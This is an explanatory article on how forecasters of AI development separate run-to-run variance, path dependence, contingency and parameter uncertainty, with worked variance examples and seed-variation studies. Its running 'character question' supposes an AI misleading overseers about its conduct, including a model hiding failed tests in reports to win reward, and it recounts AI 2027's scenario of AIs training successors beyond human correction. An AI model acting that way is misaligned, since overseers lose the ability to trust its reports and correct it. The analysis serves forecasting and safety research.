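# Run-to-run variance, path dependence and contingency in forecasts of AI development

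## AI forecasts and the sources of their uncertainty

Forecasts of AI development estimate when AI systems will reach particular abilities, how fast they will then improve, and how they will behave. Companies, governments and research groups use them to decide how much to spend on safety work and how soon new rules must be ready. These estimates can change quickly. In August 2026, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular AI forecasts, put even odds on an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff arriving before 2029. By November, all of the group's authors thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

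Forecasters usually give a range of dates with probabilities attached, and a wide range can have several causes. Two attempts to train the same model may come out differently (run-to-run variance). An early decision may affect everything that comes after it (path dependence). The outcome may depend on particular events that could have gone otherwise (contingency), and some of those events may be missing from the forecast (radical contingency). The forecaster may also not know some fixed quantity that better data would reveal (parameter uncertainty). All of these look like the same wide curve on a chart, so telling them apart requires knowing roughly how developers make a model and how forecasters make a forecast.

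### How developers make a model

A large language model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that uses them to turn text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. The largest models have many billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities are useful, and one complete execution of this procedure is called a training run.

The training run starts with small random weights. If all the weights started equal, the units in each layer of the network would receive identical corrections and stay copies of one another. Computers generate the random values by a fixed rule from a starting number, the random seed. The same seed gives the same starting weights every time, and it usually also determines the order of the training text.

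Pretraining comes next and uses most of the text. A program feeds the model passages from a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and scores each prediction by its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss. In symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w represents the weights, ∇L the slope of the loss and η the step size. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so a small difference early in the run can, at least in principle, carry forward.

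A pretrained model continues text, which does not by itself make it a helpful assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the steps behind the high-scoring ones more likely. This adds further randomness, because the model generates its attempts by random sampling. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers this as a reason why the speed-up it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

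During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Developers can resume from a checkpoint after a crash, and researchers can go back to one and continue the same run under different conditions. Finally, testers evaluate the model by giving it tasks and recording how it does. A common measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

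### Three ways to forecast

Compute-trend models project AI capability from growth in computing power, research effort and efficiency. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the number of operations per second in a human brain and forecast human-level AI for 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to *train* something like a brain. She counted better algorithms as extra computing, and forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is also a compute-trend model, but it sets the required effective compute by extrapolating METR's time horizons and adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Some of its inputs rest on data, and it describes the rest as intuitive guesses. It therefore uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly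 draws a value for every input from its plausible range and calculates the resulting date. The forecast is the distribution of these dates.

A stripped-down relative of these models shows the mechanics. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that U − 1 doubles every d months. The wait until uplift reaches a target U* is then

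t = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)],

where U₀ is today's uplift. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That makes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three authors derive from surveys of staff at the AI developer Anthropic, the wait falls to 15. Nothing in the formula is random. Whatever spread comes out of it went in through the guesses about U₀, U* and d.

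A scenario forecast tells a story about the future step by step. The best known is *AI 2027*, in which a race between American and Chinese developers leads to AI far beyond human ability. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Later they added a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. Every specific claim makes the whole story less likely to come true, as co-author Eli Lifland conceded in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He still thought the detail was worthwhile because specific claims give other people something to dispute.

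Forecasters who use historical analogies reason from how earlier technologies or events turned out, and the difficulty is choosing the comparison. The AI Futures Project extrapolated AI companies' revenue until it rivalled the world economy, but acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. It still gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do everything and might be the exception. Someone who takes railways or electricity as the right comparison will expect AI revenue to level off too, and the revenue figures alone cannot show which view is right.

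### Chance and ignorance

The probability of heads is one half before a fair coin is tossed, and a bettor should still say one half after the coin has landed under someone's hand. Before the toss, the probability describes chance in the world, and studying the coin won't improve the estimate, though a very good film of the thumb might. After the coin lands, the probability describes the bettor's ignorance of a fixed fact, which anyone could learn by lifting the hand.

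Repetition distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty. Tossing a coin again may change the result, but lifting the hand again from a coin that has already landed won't. The same test works for training runs, where developers can keep the recipe, change only the seed and see whether the outcome varies. A computer's random numbers follow a fixed rule, so a known seed would in theory let someone calculate the result, but nobody can do that without carrying out the run.

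Forecasts of AI often mix uncertainty about what has yet to happen with uncertainty about what is already fixed. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 at the 80th. Much of that uncertainty was of the first kind, because developers had yet to train some of the models in question. Two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discussed an estimate for a model that already existed, Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The model's weights were fixed, and so was its success rate on any given task, although a single attempt could still succeed or fail. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed, rather than measured, how long people would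 need for them, so better tasks would narrow it without any change to the model.

Forecasters are sometimes uncertain about things that a few other people have already seen evidence on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors had found most informative. An outside forecaster's uncertainty about that speed-up therefore comes partly from not having this evidence. Access to the evidence does not always resolve the uncertainty, since much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure.

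### Two example questions

Two questions will serve as examples throughout. One, the date question, is when an AI will be able to do all of a leading developer's coding. The AI Futures Project calls such a system an Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

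That threshold is higher than writing all the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In October, the head of Anthropic's platform engineering team said that Claude wrote all of her team's code, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码*. But her engineers still design the systems and check the results, and a company that would do much worse without them has not reached the threshold. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates do not account for a government order to slow down.

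The character question is whether that AI will mislead its overseers about its own conduct. "Mislead" means giving a false or slanted account of what it did when it had the information to give a true one. An overseer could test this by comparing the AI's reports with logs of its actions over many tasks, including some where the truth would count against it. The question doesn't cover what the AI ultimately wants, which is much harder to predict. *AI 2027* does give the AIs in its story a specific set of goals, but Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team had assigned that set a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

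One training run that goes badly will probably shift the arrival date of an Automated Coder by only a little, because several companies are working towards one and each does many training runs. Chance in a single run can matter more for how a deployed model behaves, because the developer runs a great many copies of one set of weights. If the run that produced those weights happened to produce a model that hides its mistakes, every copy will hide them.

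### Why the source of the spread matters

Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its next model will mislead overseers. If the 20% reflects chance variation between runs, so that each run with a new seed has an independent 20% risk, the developer can train five models and choose among them. The probability that all five mislead overseers is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But the 20% may instead reflect uncertainty about whether the training recipe always produces misleading models or never does. In that case, the probability that all five are misleading is still 20%, and paying for four extra runs does not reduce the risk.

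Selection also requires a reliable test. If all honest models and half of the misleading ones pass an evaluation, a model that passes still has an 11% chance of being misleading, even in the favourable case where runs differ by chance. This is a particular problem for the character question, since a model that misleads overseers may well mislead them during the test.

Path dependence is a reason to act early. If a habit of concealing failures takes hold at the start of training and later fine-tuning removes only part of it, cleaning up the early data does more good than the same effort at the end. The race ending of *AI 2027* follows the same pattern on a larger scale. As Lifland recounts it on AXRP, people still direct the research when a committee votes on whether to slow down. Once the AIs have automated the research, they train the next generation to share their own goals, and human corrections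 no longer have much effect. The argument against acting early is that people know least at the beginning, and a mistaken early choice can last as long as a good one.

For parameter uncertainty the remedy is more data. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a single input of the AI Futures Model, the one that governs whether growth in time horizons itself speeds up, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Running the simulation another million times would do nothing about that, because each run draws from the same guesses. New measurements might. For a date T and new data D, probability theory gives

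Var(T) = E[Var(T | D)] + Var(E[T | D]),

and since the last term cannot be negative, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data is, on average, no greater than before. That holds only on average. When a reader asked whether a year of new data should narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should in expectation but could easily do the opposite: evidence for later dates would smear the probability over more years.

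Radical contingency is harder to act on, because there is no listed quantity to measure. Anthropic names a sudden drop in the supply of computing power or electricity as one thing that could stall progress, and a forecaster can give that shock a rough probability. The company adds that there may be some other barrier it has not anticipated, and no one has data on that. Planners can still avoid relying on one course of events. A safety rule that takes effect when an AI passes a stated test will work whether that happens in 2027 or 2049, whereas a rule that starts on a fixed date may come years too late. But the test-based rule assumes that a suitable test will exist, which is not certain given the trouble that Kinniment and colleagues report with measuring current models.

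## Definitions of run-to-run variance, path dependence and contingency

To calculate how much of a 20% risk comes from chance and how much from ignorance, a forecaster needs quantitative definitions. Three symbols are enough for most of what follows. Y is the outcome. For the date question, Y is a date. For the character question, Y can be 1 if the AI misleads its overseers and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of Y is the probability that the model is deceptive. D is an early decision, such as which examples a developer uses first in fine-tuning. S is the set of facts that are already fixed but unknown to the forecaster, such as how often the program that scores the model's answers fails to catch a false answer.

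### The definitions

Run-to-run variance is the variance of Y with D and S fixed:

Var(Y | D = d, S = s).

Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. Once the decision and the facts are fixed, training runs can differ only by chance, through the starting weights, the order of the data, and the random sampling in reinforcement learning.

Whether something is a chance element depends on who controls it. Differences in the order of the training text normally count as run-to-run variance, but if a developer decides to put all the computer code first, the order becomes part of D. The starting weights are partly a chance element, because the developer chooses their typical size and the seed determines the individual values.

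Path dependence is the difference in expected Y between setting D to one value, b, and setting it to another, a:

δ(s) = E[Y | do(D = b), S = s] − E[Y | do(D = a), S = s].

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets D on purpose rather than just observing it. Later conditions must also be the same under both options. A developer who trains on sloppy examples from start to finish will probably get a sloppy model, but that is the ordinary effect of a continuing cause. Path dependence occurs if the developer switches to good examples halfway through, trains exactly as a more careful developer would from then on, and still ends up with a sloppier model than the careful developer's.

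To measure contingency, one starts from an outcome that did occur and works out whether it would have occurred without some particular earlier event. If a developer chose option b and the model turned out deceptive, the contingency of that outcome on that choice is

P(Y would have been 0 under a | D = b and Y = 1).

The philosopher John Beatty distinguishes this kind of dependence on particular events from unpredictability. Such dependence concerns a single case, so it is harder to establish than an average effect.

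### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance divides the overall spread of a forecast into three terms:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | D, S)] + E[Var(E[Y | D, S] | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

- E[Var(Y | D, S)] is the run-to-run variance, averaged over the possible decisions and facts. This is the part due to chance.
- E[Var(E[Y | D, S] | S)] is the part due to the decision. For each possible state of the facts, it measures how far apart the options put the expected outcome.
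- Var(E[Y | S]) is the part due to ignorance. It measures how much the expected outcome would change if the forecaster learned S.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the forecaster thinks the scoring program is equally likely to be strict or lax about false answers. The forecaster also thinks the developer is equally likely to begin fine-tuning with candid reports, which admit mistakes, or polished reports, which gloss over them, and that this choice is independent of how strict the scoring is. The chance of a deceptive model is then as follows.

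| | Candid reports first | Polished reports first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lax scoring | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The overall probability is 0.4. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

For the chance term, the same formula gives 0.09, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24 for the four cells, which average 0.205. For the decision term, both options under strict scoring lie 0.2 from their average, which gives 0.2² = 0.04. Under lax scoring, both lie 0.1 from their average, which gives 0.1² = 0.01. The decision term is the average of these two results, 0.025. For the ignorance term, the row averages of 0.3 and 0.5 each lie 0.1 from the overall average of 0.4, which gives 0.01. The three terms add up to 0.24. Chance makes up 85% of this total, the decision 10% and ignorance 4%.

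The decision can still matter even though chance dominates the variance in Y. Chance dominates largely because Y is the result of a single run, and a single yes-or-no result is hard to predict unless its probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose Y were instead the share of deceptive models among 100 independent runs, all with the same early examples and the same scoring program. The chance term would shrink a hundredfold, to about 0.002, while the other two terms stayed the same. The decision would then account for about two thirds of the variance, and the forecaster's ignorance for just over a quarter. These shares differ from the single-run shares only because the forecaster is predicting a different quantity.

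The ignorance term is also the amount by which learning S, the strictness of the scoring, would reduce the variance on average, here from 0.24 to 0.23. If the scoring turned out to be lax, though, the probability of a deceptive model would be 0.5 and the variance would rise to 0.25. The AI Futures Project made the same point in its reply to its reader about a year of new data.

The three-way split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. Starting with the decision instead of the facts gives 0.0225 for the decision and 0.0125 for ignorance. The 0.0025 that moves between the two terms when the order changes belongs to both jointly, because the choice of examples matters more under strict scoring than under lax scoring. The chance term is the same either way. The discrepancy is minor here, but where the effect of a decision depends heavily on unknown facts, a forecaster should report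 the joint part separately instead of assigning it to either term.

### The share of a decision and its effect

The even odds on candid and polished reports were the forecaster's guess about what the developer would do. With probability q on polished reports, the decision term becomes

q(1 − q) × (0.4² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.1 × q(1 − q),

where 0.4 and 0.2 are the effects of the decision under strict and lax scoring. At q = 0.5 this gives the 0.025 from before. At q = 0.9 it gives 0.009, and at q = 1 it gives zero. Throughout, the effect of choosing polished over candid reports remains an extra 0.3 on the probability of deception, averaged over the two kinds of scoring.

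So if a forecaster is certain that the developer will start with polished reports, that decision contributes nothing to the forecaster's uncertainty, even though reversing it would cut the risk from 55% to 25%. Someone who looks only for the largest source of variance will overlook decisions that everyone expects to go one way, and those may be the most important ones for anyone who could still influence the developer.

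Conversely, an average effect of zero can hide path dependence. If polished reports raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.5 under strict scoring and lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1 under lax scoring, the average effect would be zero, but the decision term would still be 0.04. It is therefore safer to state path dependence separately for each state of the facts and average later, if at all.

The "do" in the definition also matters in practice. Suppose developers have some idea of how lax their scoring is and compensate for it, so that 90% of those with lax scoring start with candid reports, compared with only 10% of those with strict scoring. An outsider who compared the finished models would find 37% deceptive after candid reports and 51% after polished ones. This gap of 14 percentage points is less than half the true average effect of 30, because the candid reports went mostly to developers with lax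 scoring, whose models were already more likely to become deceptive. Comparisons between real AI companies can have the same error, since companies do not choose their methods at random.

Measuring contingency requires even more information. Suppose a developer with strict scoring chose polished reports and got a deceptive model. Half of all seeds lead to deception with polished reports, and a tenth do with candid ones. If that tenth lies entirely within the half, one in five of the deceptive models would have been deceptive anyway, and the contingency is 80%. If the two sets of seeds do not overlap, all of the deceptive models would have been honest with candid reports, and the contingency is 100%. The averages in the table are consistent with both possibilities. Under lax scoring, they are consistent with a wider range, from 33% to 100%. The developer could find out whether this one model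 would have been deceptive anyway by running the same seed again with candid reports, but nobody can rerun the history of the AI industry with the same accidents and one decision changed.

### Why radical contingency has no term

The law of total variance applies to a complete list of outcomes with a probability for each. No variance can be assigned to an outcome missing from the list, because it has no probability and no distance from the mean. In the example, Y can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that by the time the character question comes due, companies have stopped running one identifiable AI and use constantly changing mixtures of models, so nobody can tell which model wrote a given report. The answer would then be neither 0 nor 1, and no term in the sum would cover it.

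Adding a catch-all entry, "something else", with a probability of perhaps 5% does little to help a forecaster estimate the variance of the arrival date. If "something else" delays the AI by ten years, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 square years to the variance. If it delays the AI by fifty years, it adds about 119, and if it means that the AI never arrives, the date has no finite variance. A forecaster who cannot describe the event has no basis for choosing between these figures. Including the catch-all is still more honest about the forecast's limits, because readers can see from the 5% how much the forecaster distrusts the list, but the 5% does not measure the spread of possible dates.

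Events missing from a forecast can also change the probability of an outcome that the forecast includes. For example, a new law might force developers to publish their models' logs and so make deception rarer in every cell of the table. The table's probabilities would then be wrong, but the calculation would not reveal the error, because the three terms add up to the total for any set of probabilities.

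### Reliable results and deliberate nudges

Writers on machine learning use "path dependence" in several senses. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a forum post about large language models, calls fine-tuning path-dependent if different random seeds and starting weights affect how the final model performs and behaves. This is run-to-run variance by the definitions above. *Speculation on path dependance in large language models* compares path dependence to the butterfly effect, since small changes in how a developer trains a model lead to large changes in the result. The comparison fits both a change of seed and a deliberate change of method, but the result of training can be sensitive to one and not the other.

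An exchange on an online forum for AI alignment researchers turned on exactly this. One participant was ready to bet that most current kinds of network show basically no path dependence, and gave as the reason that training replicates so well. Another participant took the other side of the bet and pointed to a small demonstration on a website. The network in it had two layers and was 500 units wide, and it learned to classify points in a toy dataset. A selector on the site let the user switch on L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

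L′(w) = L(w) + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight adds to the loss in proportion to its size, so training pushes many weights towards zero.

The network learned one boundary between the classes without the penalty and another with the penalty on throughout. The participant then applied the penalty for only about the first 100 steps. The resulting boundary differed from the one learned without any penalty, and it lasted for at least 5,000 steps. This is a clear case of path dependence as defined above, because the training conditions in these two runs differed only during those early steps. The penalty may have driven both the incoming and the outgoing weights of some units to zero. Such units no longer affect the output, and ordinary training cannot restore them because the slope of the loss with respect to their weights is zero or nearly so.

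The same participant argued that one would least expect the path to matter for a very wide network trained on a simple dataset, using exact gradients rather than estimates from random samples of the data. If the path mattered even there, good replication proved little. A training process might reach the same end state from 99.9999999999999% of random starts and still be highly path dependent, because a simple nudge could bring about the remaining outcome. That outcome has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵, or one in 2⁵⁰, which is the chance of correctly calling fifty coin tosses in a row. On this argument, a hundred training steps with a penalty can achieve something comparable.

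The first participant agreed with this picture of training and accepted that someone who deliberately applied that much pressure could very probably push a network into a different end state. But the first participant wouldn't call that path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference across the runs that the training process actually produces.

The two participants were talking about different parts of the same expression. For a single state of the facts, the decision term is q(1 − q)δ², where q is the probability of the nudge and δ is its effect. The participant who relied on replication was thinking of q, which was practically zero and made the whole term vanish. The one with the demonstration was thinking of δ, which may be close to 1. Defining path dependence as a difference in expected outcomes follows the second usage, which is better suited to forecasts of AI because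 training methods are chosen rather than drawn at random like seeds. If a company decides to use a penalty early in training because it saves money, q jumps from almost nothing to 1 for that company, and even a thousand earlier runs that all agreed with one another provide no information about what will happen.

Calling neural networks path dependent means little unless we specify a particular decision and a particular outcome. If every possible nudge counts, all training is path dependent, because somebody could always overwrite a network's weights with those of a different one. A more useful claim is that the final boundary depends on whether the penalty is on for the first 100 steps. Someone can check that claim, and a forecaster can then ask how likely anyone is to make that choice.

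The demonstration shows a lasting effect in one small network. The figure of one in 10¹⁵ is part of a further claim, that random starts would almost never produce the same boundary. Repeated runs could hardly confirm that claim, because even if 1,000 runs all ended in the same place, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 0.3%.

### Which outcome, and when

A third participant in the exchange suggested that path dependence might be low for the loss and moderate to high for a network's internal representations and specific behaviours. This is consistent with the definition above, because δ is calculated separately for each outcome. For example, two models can predict text equally well but differ in how often they admit a mistake.

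*Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, covers three simple tasks: recognising handwritten digits, adding numbers as on a clock face (where 9 plus 5 makes 2), and identifying the phases of the Ising model, a physics model of a magnet. The researchers induced two learning paths for each task. On one, the network's performance on training data and on new data improved together. On the other, known as grokking, the network learned only after a long period of overtraining. The networks arrived at the same features of the data by both paths but encoded them differently. The path makes no difference to someone who wants to know which features the network uses, but the difference in encoding could be decisive for someone who hopes to build a detector of some feature in one network and use it on another.

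Sometimes an early choice changes the spread of outcomes but not the average. *Speculative inferences* gives a possible example, based on results from smaller models. Networks that had learned nearly all they could from pretraining developed similar internal mechanisms when fine-tuned several times, while networks further from that point did not. On this account, the choice of how long to pretrain affects the run-to-run variance of fine-tuning. A difference in expected Y would reflect this effect if Y were the distance between two models fine-tuned with different seeds, but not if Y were, say, the average score on a test. For a developer who plans to train several models and pick the best one, the spread may matter more than the average.

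It also takes time to see whether an effect lasts. *Path dependence*, a set of course notes on the mathematics of such processes, distinguishes path dependence in the outcome of a given period from path dependence in the long-run result. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball at random from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the expected long-run share of red is two thirds, and if it is blue, one third. If each ball is instead returned with one of the opposite colour, the chance of red on the second draw is one third after a red first draw and two thirds after a blue one, but the long-run share of red approaches one half either way. An early fine-tuning choice could behave like either urn, and tests shortly afterwards would not show which.

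The same-colour urn also shows that one early event can count as chance or as a decision. If nobody controls the first draw, the long-run share has a variance of 1/12, all of it run-to-run variance. If somebody picks the first ball by hand, the first draw becomes D, with a causal effect of one third, and the remaining variance is 1/18. The urn follows the same rule after the first draw in both cases. Seeds and path dependence are easy to confuse in practice because an accident at the start of training can last for the same reasons that a choice can.

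### Noise that arrives early or late

Small changes can have large, unpredictable effects. *The Butterfly Effect*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a "chaotic" phase at the start of training, in which even extremely small disturbances reliably cause otherwise identical training runs to diverge. The researchers measured, among other things, how far apart the two runs' final weights were and the loss barrier between them, which is how far the loss rises on the straight line from one set of weights to the other. A high barrier suggests that the two networks have found separate solutions.

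Runs can diverge in this way without path dependence in the sense of a difference in expected outcomes. If a tiny disturbance scatters the runs in all directions, each run ends up somewhere else but their average doesn't change, so δ is zero. A developer could not use such a disturbance to make models more honest. The L1 penalty is different because it pushes every run in a similar direction.

The effect of these disturbances fades quickly as training goes on, according to *The Butterfly Effect*. But it is easy to construct the reverse case, in which runs differ because of noise at the end and early choices make no difference at all. Let a quantity x change at each step by the rule

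xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + εₜ,

where εₜ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Start two sets of runs 10 units apart. After 100 steps, the difference between their averages is 10 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 0.001, so the starting point has no lasting effect worth mentioning. The individual runs in either set still vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.3, and more than 98% of their variance comes from the last 20 steps. Someone who saw only the finished runs would find plenty of variation and might well put it down to their early history.

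Reinforcement learning could work like this for the character question, because it comes late and adds its own randomness. In some runs the model may happen to hide a failed test in its report and get a high score, and training will then make that behaviour more common. In other runs the model may never try it. If the behaviour emerges equally often after candid and after polished early examples, cleaning up those examples won't help, however much the finished models differ. The developer would do better to fix the scoring program, or to repeat the last stage several times from a saved checkpoint and choose among the resulting models, provided that a test can distinguish the honest ones.

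## How much repeated training runs differ

Two models trained with different seeds will nearly always get different test scores, even if they are equally good. A model samples its answers at random, so the same weights may score 60% on one attempt and 63% on the next. A test also has a limited number of questions, and the lower-scoring model might have scored higher on a different set. Run-to-run variance is the difference that remains after accounting for answer sampling and the choice of questions.

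### Three layers of noise

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of AI agents tested on a set of game maps, gives a formula that keeps the layers apart. Replace the maps with questions, and let R training runs each answer Q questions K times. The variance of the average score is then

Var(ȳ) = σ²(run)/R + σ²(run × question)/(RQ) + σ²(sampling)/(RQK) + σ²(question)/Q.

The first term comes from real differences in quality between runs. The second comes from differences in which questions are easier for each run. The third comes from sampling the answers, and the fourth from the choice of questions, some of which are harder for every model. Asking each question more times shrinks only the third term. A longer test shrinks every term except the first, which shrinks only with more training runs.

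On a short test, other sources of noise can hide the differences between training runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models on the same mathematics tests 20 times each. On tests of 30 and 40 questions, scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points with no change to the weights. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that a model which solves half of a set of 164 programming problems has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 points. Wang counts answer sampling and training seeds together as "prediction noise", since both change the answer to a fixed question. Forecasters need to separate them, because users of a deployed model get new samples every day, but all from a single training run.

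Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters (weights) each. The models read the same 210 billion tokens (words and word fragments) in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. The table shows the spread between runs and the noise from testing on a finite set of questions, both in percentage points.

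| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from finite questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that the spread between runs is generally well below the 95% interval for the questions, but they compare one standard deviation with nearly two standard errors. The right-hand column divides their intervals by 1.96 to give one standard error, and on some of the long tests the spread between runs is larger than that.

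The spread between runs on a fixed test overstates how much the models differ in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with identical settings. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage came almost entirely from happening to do well on particular images. Jordan estimated that the variance in true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.

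The result did not hold when training was unstable or when the test data differed systematically from the training data. In both cases, the runs really did differ. The second exception complicates forecasts of AI behaviour, since people put deployed models into situations their developers never trained them on.

### Fifty pretraining runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public set of repeated language-model runs. It added 45 runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed determined both the starting weights and which text went into each batch.

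At a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent from seed to seed. The individual answers were less so. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two runs give the same answer and pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled near 0.5. If answers spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs pick the same option 62.5% of the time. So two models with practically the same score can disagree on more than a third of the questions.

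In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the loss spiked during training and final accuracy fell more than two standard deviations below the average. This happened in none of the 40 runs at smaller sizes. If the two failures were distributed at random among all 50 runs, the chance that both would be at the largest size is only about 4%, so size may have played a part. But two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 56%.

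The researchers also tried to spot the failures early by sorting checkpoints into five states based on summary statistics of the weights. The two bad runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores dropped. But reliably predicting a run's final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which time 84% of the training compute had been used.

Loss varies very little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072. If the variances from the two sources added, the joint standard deviation would be about 0.0105. Five runs per condition are too few to be sure, but either source alone seems to produce nearly the whole spread.

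Scores on individual tests are less dependable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data order fixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The average score across tests stayed between 54.0 and 54.5, while the measured effect of one training technique on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. Averaging over many tests cancels much of the random variation in individual scores.

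### How predictions drift apart and come back

Comparing only the runs' answers leaves out how confident each run was. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares their full probabilities, using five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size.

They started with a passage cut off at some point. Each run assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between runs A and B is

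KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log [A(x) / B(x)],

summed over all possible next tokens x. It equals the extra loss from predicting with B's probabilities when the tokens really follow A's. Suppose only two continuations are possible, and A gives them 0.8 and 0.2 while B gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. In the other direction it is 0.22. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of runs and over a sample of 4,662 tokens in context. Zero would mean that the seed made no difference to the predictions.

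The average distance between runs went through four phases. Until about step 16, every run gave nearly equal probability to all tokens, and the distance barely changed. Between steps 16 and 256, the runs became much more alike as they all learned how common each word is. From step 256 to about 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply. After that they slowly became more alike again, starting when they formed induction heads, which are parts of a network that pick up a pattern from earlier in the text and continue it.

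Loss fell throughout, even while the runs were becoming less similar. This was possible because the runs were all wrong in the same way at step 256, and each then improved differently.

Runs of larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", and less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they had started. The seed can probably matter most in rare situations, because the training text does least to determine the answer there.

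### Luck near a threshold

The random seed can also determine whether a model has an ability at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of seeds to train small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one from runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and one from runs that had not.

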